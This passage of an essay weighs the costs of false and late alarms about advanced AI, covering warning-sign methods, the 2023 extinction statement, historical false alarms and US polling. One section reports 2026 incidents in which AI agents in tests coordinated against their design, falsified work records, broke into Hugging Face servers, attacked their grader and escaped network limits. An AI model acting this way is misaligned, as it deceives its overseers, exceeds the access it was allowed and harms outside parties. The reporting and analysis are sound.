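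### A method for finding signs

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, tried to choose warning signs more systematically. In their method, experts list the milestones on the way to an important event, such as human-level AI, and draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B when progress on A makes progress on B possible. A milestone is a canary, or warning sign, if it has many outgoing arrows or if all later milestones depend on it.

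They recommended asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher knows very well what today's methods can't do but has no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. They also wanted the public to debate the results, so that the people AI will affect could influence it before companies deployed it.

As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone took limitations that 25 experts had named in interviews and drew the arrows themselves. They arrived at three tentative canaries:

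- **Variable-binding:** keeping track of which property belongs to which thing, for example that the cup is red and the plate is blue.
- **Flexible memory:** storing knowledge, reusing it and revising it as new information comes in.
- **Positing unobservables:** using ideas that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

They expected variable-binding to come before grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models became good at grammar without anyone announcing that they had achieved variable-binding. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described a mechanism for it in 2023, by examining models that could already write fluently. Memory is still a weakness, since models mostly rely on stored notes instead of learning from experience, yet they have solved research-level mathematics. The expected order was a rough illustration, and it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast.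 But if researchers can find a warning sign only by examining a finished system, it won't give them much notice.

Cremer and Whittlestone warned that maps of AI milestones would be very uncertain, that progress after an early warning sign might be too fast for anyone to prepare, and that a good map could help developers reach the milestones sooner. They still preferred an imperfect map to none, and thought it better to monitor some false signs than to miss a real one.

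### ChatGPT and the statements of 2023

ChatGPT was the first event that many people outside the field took as a warning sign. What people could say about AI without embarrassment then changed quickly. On 30 March 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing quoted Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

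The Center for AI Safety, the Californian non-profit that organised the statement, wrote that it was partly meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. Grace had recommended something similar. She had argued that news of Hawking's worry about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because it gave other people permission to worry. The statement gave that permission on a larger scale and did not depend on a new discovery.

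It made people freer to speak about the danger, but it didn't produce agreement on how close or how serious that danger was. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, and knew as much as anyone about how the machines worked. Hinton said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He and Bengio signed, while LeCun called fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

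In surveys taken after ChatGPT's release, researchers expected human-level machines sooner, as Grace would have predicted, but their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe did not change.

The timing fits Yudkowsky's account better. Most people reacted when OpenAI released ChatGPT for free, a commercial decision that had little to do with how close AGI was. If OpenAI had released it two years later, much of the alarm would probably have come later too.

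### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, with no access to the outside world. But the agents contacted one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and falsified records of their work. Eventually 688 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026).

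The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and saw some private data. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that they also tried to break into the system that graded them. That makes the incident an elaborate case of reward hacking, one of the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

There was plenty of warning before the attack. Agents first made contact with one another in May. On 27 June an OpenAI security system raised an alert. According to Qubit, the engineers on duty saw that the unusual traffic came from the tests and let the tests continue. The attack came about two weeks later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed unusual activity and five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible.

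A real alarm had gone off in time, and nobody had stopped the tests. The engineers had an innocent explanation, just as the students had assumed they were seeing steam. There is no evidence that the engineers feared looking foolish, and they may just have been busy. Either way, a standing rule to stop the test until somebody had explained the alert would probably have prevented the attack. This is good evidence for Grace's advice to decide on a response in advance.

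The public also learned the scale of the incident only gradually. On 22 July, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) described a single agent. Five weeks later, outside investigators had traced hundreds. OpenAI then called the incident a "warning shot" to the world, according to the headline of Muncaster (2026). In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, an expert said that what happens inside frontier AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

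OpenAI was not the only company to have such an incident. During an evaluation, an Anthropic model released harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers, and then got into a security company's systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

Nobody disputes that these incidents happened, but people drew different conclusions from them. Qubit presents the OpenAI case largely as a series of human mistakes. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the test tasks were faulty, some of them impossible, and OpenAI had trained the models never to give up. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

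Both can be right, because better tests would have prevented this attack, and companies that make such mistakes with today's agents will probably make some with stronger agents. So far the merely annoying machines have come first, as Brooks predicted, but it is less clear how well people have adapted.

### What the companies and officials did next

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

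On 20 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

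Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so it was not prompted by that admission.

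These reactions were stronger than any that immediately followed ChatGPT's release. Companies gave up time and money within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's expectation that people would remain in much the same state until the end. The incidents also showed developers losing control of their own systems, which test scores can't show.

They still weren't a fire alarm in his sense, because they didn't make it common knowledge that everyone should now act. Zuckerberg, for example, saw no need for a joint slowdown, and the companies that paused each decided for themselves what to stop and for how long. The second escape also suggests that OpenAI hadn't learned enough from the first, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about institutions.

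Grace's account of a gradual rise fits the period from 2023 to 2026 better. Each event persuaded more people, and some of them made sacrifices in response. But she didn't claim that the rise would be fast enough. If Amodei is right about six to twelve months, there is hardly time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty. A break-in can serve as a warning only if someone detects it, and agents that falsify their records, as these did, may not leave such obvious traces next time.

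In November, after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected "SI", or superintelligence. Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks and thought they were unrelated. IBTimes UK reported more ordinary causes, including a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Yudkowsky had written in 2017 that any general panic about AI would rest on terrible reasoning and coincide with real danger only by chance.

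## What a false alarm costs, and what a late one costs

Governments have no warning sign that everyone trusts, so their decisions about advanced AI may be wrong in either direction. They can spend money and lose credibility over a danger that turns out to be slight, or wait until the best remedies no longer work. Zuckerberg and the Etzionis worried mostly about the first mistake, while Musk and Russell worried mostly about the second.

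### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple model shows what each side has to believe. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Acting early pays when

*p*(1 − *s*)*L* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *s* is the chance that, if it is real, a clear sign comes while a late response would still work.
- *L* is the loss that only timely action averts.
- *C* is the cost of acting early.
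- *K* is the cost of lost credibility if nothing happens.

The left side is the expected loss that early action prevents. It shrinks as *s* rises, because a government that can count on a timely sign can wait for it before acting. In all three cases below, *p* is 0.05, *L* is 100 and *C* is 2.

| Case | Benefit of acting early | Cost | Act early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign will come, and a false alarm costs no credibility (*s* = 0, *K* = 0) | 5 | 2 | Yes |
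| A timely sign is likely (*s* = 0.7, *K* = 0) | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| A false alarm is embarrassing (*s* = 0, *K* = 4) | 5 | 5.8 | No |

People can therefore agree about how likely and how bad the danger is and still disagree about whether to act. When Obama said that later generations would see AGI coming, he was assuming a high *s*. Yudkowsky, in his essay on fire alarms, in effect argues that *s* is close to zero.

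The model leaves out the cost of a late response. A government that waits for a sign still has to pay for its response, which may cost far more than early action would have. Suppose it costs 20. In the second case, waiting then has an extra expected cost of 0.05 × 0.7 × 20, or 0.7. This raises the benefit of acting early from 1.5 to 2.2, so acting early becomes the better choice. The model also leaves out the possibility that early action may fail or make things worse. Finally, it treats the decision as all or nothing, although a government can start with something cheap and do more as it learns more.

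### How improbable is improbable enough?

If *s* and *K* are zero, acting early is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. With *C* at 2, *p* has to be above 2 per cent if *L* is 100, but only above 0.02 per cent if *L* is 10,000. The worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) thought that even well-qualified people forget this principle because it has no catchy name, so he offered his title, *Big bang, low bar*, as a slogan.

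His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers at first agreed, but NASA officials objected, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers, the shuttle launched, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but when the physicist Richard Feynman asked engineers, they estimated the actual risk at about one in 100.

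For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggested borrowing a crude standard from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. The standard is looser than it sounds, since a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people is still 800 expected deaths. But nobody can show that a new technology is that safe, or tell a risk of one in ten million from one in ten thousand. The standard makes sense as a reason to investigate, because investigating has a small *C*. A ban has a much larger *C*, so justifying one takes a much larger *p*.

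Price also argued that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss the danger. He took the idea from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who noted that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing heart attacks, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. He thinks the case of AI is like that of the emergency room. But an emergency room can tolerate false alarms because each one takes only a few hours and some tests, and Price says little about the consequences of false alarms about AI.

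One objection is that the probabilities are guesswork. Price answered that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to go on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger's threat is so enormous that even a tiny chance of it being true seems to oblige you to hand over your wallet. Price replied that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is fair, but it also means that anyone who accepts a figure such as the median AI researcher's 5 per cent doesn't need his slogan. It matters more for people such as Dubhashi and Lappin, who called the probability of superintelligence exceedingly small. If Price is right, they have to explain how small it is and how they know.

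### Acting while it is still easy

Acting usually gets harder the longer people wait. This is half of the dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 and Governors Ducey and Hickenlooper came across in 2017. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes a passage saying that by the time people know enough about a technology's harmful effects to justify controlling it, "control has become costly and slow".

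More study doesn't necessarily solve this. Nobody could have learned what cars would do to cities by examining a prototype more carefully, for example. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, many effects become evident only after companies have sold a technology widely and it has become part of people's social and economic lives.

Collingridge therefore recommended decisions that people can correct later. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised, expensive equipment.

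Frontier AI does badly by this standard, because a handful of companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and their investors expect a return, although a handful of companies is easier to inspect than thousands. Reversible measures also reduce *C* and *K*, since an official who can easily withdraw a rule loses less if the danger turns out to be slight. But Collingridge's advice depends on somebody still being able to correct the mistake, and people who fear losing control of AI doubt that anybody will be.

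### Counting late and false alarms

The European Environment Agency has collected the best-known set of late alarms. Its first volume, in 2001, contained 14 case studies in which officials had early warnings and did not act on them. They include asbestos, which led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer, and the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but found none they thought suitable.

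The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to fill this gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles, several of them by critics of regulation. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence, meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Their list divides as follows:

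| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy created, or would have created, another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine cases were saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with late ones, and that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

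This goes further than their evidence allows. They started from a list of complaints about regulation, while the agency's editors had picked famous disasters for the first volume. Neither is a fair sample of warnings, so neither can be used to estimate how often warnings are false. The verdicts are also open to dispute. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the review labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. If half of the 32 uncertain cases prove harmless, the list will contain 20 false alarms, not four.

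The definition matters even more for AI. A small 1998 study, which the journal has since retracted, suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and it frightened many British parents into refusing the vaccine for their children. This was a harmful false alarm in the ordinary sense, but Hansen and Tickner left it out of their four because no regulator acted on it.

The review does show that people who complain about false alarms are often wrong. Twenty-eight of their examples were real dangers, including damage to the ozone layer, where warnings led to action.

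A warning that works can also look false afterwards. The agency's researchers considered studying the "millennium bug", according to edie. This was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The repairs fixed some real faults, but countries that had done much less also had few problems, so people still argue about how much of the spending was necessary.

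### Swine flu and famine

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts unanimously advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country, and he said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million Americans were vaccinated. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the syndrome was clearly more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme, and the expected epidemic did not occur.

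By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the programme and the 4,100 resulting lawsuits cost roughly $225 million. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed 70,000 people in the country and cost it $7 billion. Counting only money, and assuming that the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss, the programme was worth running if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 3 per cent. Hansen and Tickner are right that the decision was not obviously foolish when Ford made it.

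The government could still have done better. One member of its vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. In the model's terms, they thought *s* was low, which was reasonable after 1957, when only about half of the doses were used. But evidence that arrived that year suggested the virus was mild. British researchers had given it to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The government could have continued making the vaccine while it reconsidered whether to vaccinate people.

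The false alarm also brought some benefits, including a national system for tracking disease. Sencer lost his job.

Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts were a worse mistake. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere over the next two decades, but far fewer than he predicted, and food production grew faster than the population. Little of this was due to his warning, because India and Pakistan were already planting the new high-yield wheat when the book came out.

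Ehrlich supported a proposal to cut off food aid to countries he considered beyond saving, including India. If the American government had agreed, people would have died because of a mistaken forecast. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure or by force. Many others had called for population control, and Indian officials had their own reasons, so Ehrlich bears only a little of the blame. But the episode shows how large *C* can become when people are sure of a catastrophe. Ehrlich remained famous and kept his professorship. Much of the damage to credibility fell on other environmental scientists, whose critics still bring up his forecasts half a century later.

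### Do people stop listening?

The best evidence on *K* comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties across the country from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

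Their data were on deaths, not on how people responded to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people about their responses within a month of a warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. By their published figures, ten percentage points more false alarms were associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of acting. Yet people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. That makes it harder to explain why false alarms would make people less likely to act.

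A larger set of surveys found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Forecasters still worry about false alarms. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the forecaster Spann said he had no doubt that they had killed people in 2011 in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 per cent of warnings were false.

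The effect is probably real in some places, but not large enough to make people ignore warnings altogether. It is hard to say what this means for AI, because a tornado warning turns out right or wrong within an hour or so and some families hear dozens of them, while a warning about AGI may take decades to test. Trainor and colleagues found that many people distinguish a reasonable warning that came to nothing from one that nobody should have given, and this may carry over to AI. About 41 per cent described a false alarm as the first kind and 35 per cent as the second. The first kind probably does less damage to trust, though they did not show this.

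People who warn honestly of an unlikely danger will usually seem to have raised a false alarm. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes a boy whose fellow villagers stop coming after two false alarms, although he had said each time that the chance of a wolf was only 5 per cent. If he is right about the odds, no wolf will appear in ten warnings about 60 per cent of the time, and in twenty warnings about 36 per cent of the time. Twenty false alarms in a row would be only about two and a half times as likely if the true chance were half a per cent each time, so they are a reason to trust him somewhat less but a poor reason to stop listening.

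The villagers can still be right to stay at home. A reader who replied to the blog post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* imagined a shepherd for whom a wolf is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and neighbours for whom it is only 10 times as bad. At a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, the shepherd should shout and the neighbours should ignore him. With AI, a person who cares a great deal about future generations may similarly have a much larger *L* than a finance minister who has to balance this year's budget, so the two can reasonably respond differently to the same probability.

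Fear of blame can also keep people from giving a warning. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in *Crying wolf* that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if nothing happened. Since the warner personally bears much of *K* while everyone shares the benefit of a correct warning, people should give too few warnings. With AI, however, warnings can also bring attention, donations and book sales, which encourage people to give them.

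### GPT-2

AI has had at least one well-documented alarm of its own. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in plausible English. The company released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making it harder for others to check its work.

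OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was probably not what prevented misuse, because two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published a copy of about the same size as the full model in August, and no wave of abuse followed. This particular model seems to have posed little danger.

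That doesn't make the delay a mistake. Researchers went nine months without the full model, which is a small *C*. OpenAI could end the delay at any time, but it could not have recalled the model once people had downloaded it. Collingridge would probably have approved. OpenAI also used the time to have outside researchers study possible misuse, including extremist propaganda.

The loss of credibility was real but apparently modest. People who think AI companies advertise by frightening the public still cite GPT-2, but the episode did not keep hundreds of researchers from signing the 2023 statement on extinction, or stop companies from holding back later models. By then, though, far more capable models had given everyone new reasons for concern, so nobody can tell how much more seriously people would have taken the warnings if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2.

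### When a forecast date passes

Some people who worry about AI fear that forecasts of AGI within a few years will discredit them if the dates pass without it. This fear has some basis. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks declared that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company's model had improved itself and pulled far ahead of the others. When he said this, the scenario in *AI 2027* still had more than a year to run.

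The model at the start of this section understates this problem because it counts *K* only if the danger isn't real. Someone who predicts 2027 for a danger that arrives in 2033 still loses credibility, and does so in the years when people most need to listen. Kokotajlo's median date was already 2028 when he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, but most people will remember the year in the title.

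A warning without dates would avoid the embarrassment, but nobody could test it, and a government would not know how quickly to act. It is probably better to publish a range of dates with probabilities and score them afterwards, as Brooks does. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have kept the public's attention for decades without the war they warned of. But they mostly warned that a war could happen at any time, rather than naming a year.

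Lifland and his colleagues revised their forecast after METR's study of Anthropic. They now forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If 2027 ends without one, Sacks will have a better argument than he had in 2025. But if companies have slowed down by then, partly because of such forecasts, it will be very hard to tell whether the forecasters were wrong or people listened to them.

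## How public concern about AI has changed since 2017

In the United States, where most of the polling happens, public concern about AI has risen since 2017, though mostly in one jump. It should have fallen if years of early warnings had made people stop listening. Still, few Americans treat AI as an urgent political problem.

Poll figures on AI are easy to misread because people who agree that AI is dangerous may not rank it among the country's most important problems, or act or vote on it. For example, someone could tell a pollster that AI might kill everyone but still choose a candidate based on food prices.

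### A baseline from 2018

In the best early survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe questioned 2,000 American adults in June 2018. About 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person, about 34 per cent thought the effects would be harmful overall and 26 per cent beneficial. The 34 per cent included the 12 per cent of all respondents who chose the worst answer, "extremely bad", which listed human extinction as a possibility.

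A year after Musk addressed the governors, Americans were somewhat more worried than hopeful about very advanced AI. The median respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, decades before most researchers expected it. That forecast looks less naive now than it did then, although people who got the idea from films deserve little credit for it.

Later pollsters asked different questions, so the 12 per cent cannot be treated as the start of a trend. Comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, as Our World in Data notes. One exception is a YouGov poll in Britain, which had tracked views of the top threats to human survival for six years. The share naming AI then suddenly rose by ten points, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). This suggests that the warnings of 2017 had made little impression on the British public.

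### Questions that pollsters have repeated

The best American polling series is from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Date | Sample | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
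| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT had already been out for two weeks by the December survey, so its release alone hadn't alarmed people. Over the next eight months, OpenAI released GPT-4, and prominent researchers called for a pause and then warned that AI could cause human extinction. Any of these events could have caused the increase, as could people's own experience with chatbots.

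Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, and since mid-2024 it has conducted some interviews by telephone instead of online. These small flaws in the series don't explain the 14-point rise, because the two surveys being compared were both conducted online with the same wording.

The answers have barely changed since 2023, which is more surprising given how much AI has improved. The question may be part of the reason, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. It is also about daily life rather than catastrophe, and Pew last asked it in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

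The closest thing to a trend in concern about extinction comes from YouGov (2023), which asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov got nearly the same result later that month with different wording and a different order.

In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 43 per cent of 1,989 adults were concerned about AI causing human extinction. The figure was 36 per cent among 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then reported a rise from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent that June, when it surveyed 1,112 citizens. The smaller polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so that last rise is only just too large to put down to chance. Concern about extinction seems to have dipped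 in 2024 and then partly recovered. People may have been tiring of the warnings, or they may just have been hearing fewer of them.

The recovery in concern may be mostly among liberals. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, and by September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In another poll that month, 53 per cent of Democrats but 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). If worry about AI becomes partisan, a law that needs votes from both parties will be harder to pass.

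Concern about jobs has risen more clearly. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 to 71 per cent. On a similar question, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a rise from 56 to 70 per cent in less than a year. A much smaller share of workers, 27 per cent, worry that technology will make their own job obsolete, though that is up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Gallup).

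All of these series are American, and Americans are unusually worried. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In South Korea, for example, only 16 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025.

### How wording changes the answer

In 2026 pollsters asked Americans about AI and human extinction in several ways. The share who seemed worried ranged from about one in six to nearly three in four:

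| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| *The Argument*, May–June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

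The first figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the two Politico figures come from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The Argument's June figure is from a question about what is likely, and Quinnipiac's September figure is from a question about what is worrying. A 2 per cent chance of extinction is unlikely but still worth worrying about, so the nearly threefold difference between the two figures does not show that concern grew over the summer.

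In April 2023, 46 per cent of respondents told YouGov they were concerned that AI could cause human extinction, but fewer thought it likely. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults that month and estimated that 9 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty.

Wording also matters for policy, because politicians on either side can find a majority to quote. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a September 2026 poll that made Americans choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries. Safety was more important to 73 per cent, and staying ahead to 23 per cent. In the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted development to slow down, but that most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than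 China.

The answers on speed are more consistent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly in February 2026, and 2 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put the share who thought it was developing too fast at 64 per cent in October. A slower pace therefore had majority support before Amodei called for it. The two polls came from different organisations and asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the summer's break-ins changed anyone's mind.

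### Worry without priority

*The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters about AI. Of these, 27 per cent thought it was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put it among the two issues that mattered most to them (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their top two priorities. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two. So roughly one in thirteen of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, hardly more than among voters in general.

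One explanation is that answering "likely" in a poll has no consequences, and many people may never have thought about the question before. The question also had no date, so some may have meant the distant future. Others may believe it but see no way their vote could change anything. Jain thinks the danger will seem theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change very quickly. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared it would take a crisis to change opinion, which is close to what Musk told the governors.

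Gallup has long asked Americans an open question about what the country's most important problem is. In February 2026, 29 per cent named the government, 20 per cent immigration, 11 per cent the economy and 8 per cent inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026). AI was not among these leading answers. Legislators can infer that they can ignore AI without losing many votes. People may still think AI is harmful, since most can name only one or two problems and a war or a rise in prices easily displaces the rest.

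There is less evidence about what people do about AI than about what they think of it. The best evidence of action concerns data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI runs on. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having one built in their area, and that 48 per cent of Americans are strongly opposed. By March 2025, the research group Data Center Watch had counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed. Residents usually complain about electricity bills, water and noise, not superintelligence. They also had a planning board to complain to, while people who fear extinction have no obvious body to approach.

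### Experts and the public

Zuckerberg and other critics of early alarm often suggested that people worry about AI because they don't understand it. Experts are on the whole calmer than everyone else, which is consistent with that claim.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to rate 18 dangers, from biased decisions and financial instability to the collapse of civilisation. The voters thought the dangers more likely and more damaging than the experts did. They also wanted AI to develop more slowly.

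But the two groups ranked the dangers similarly. Both thought existential catastrophes were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but would be much worse if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks. Experts were less willing than voters to leave this to technology companies (about 15 per cent compared with 26 per cent).

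The expert sample is weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 for ten minutes' work, but only 1.5 per cent took part.

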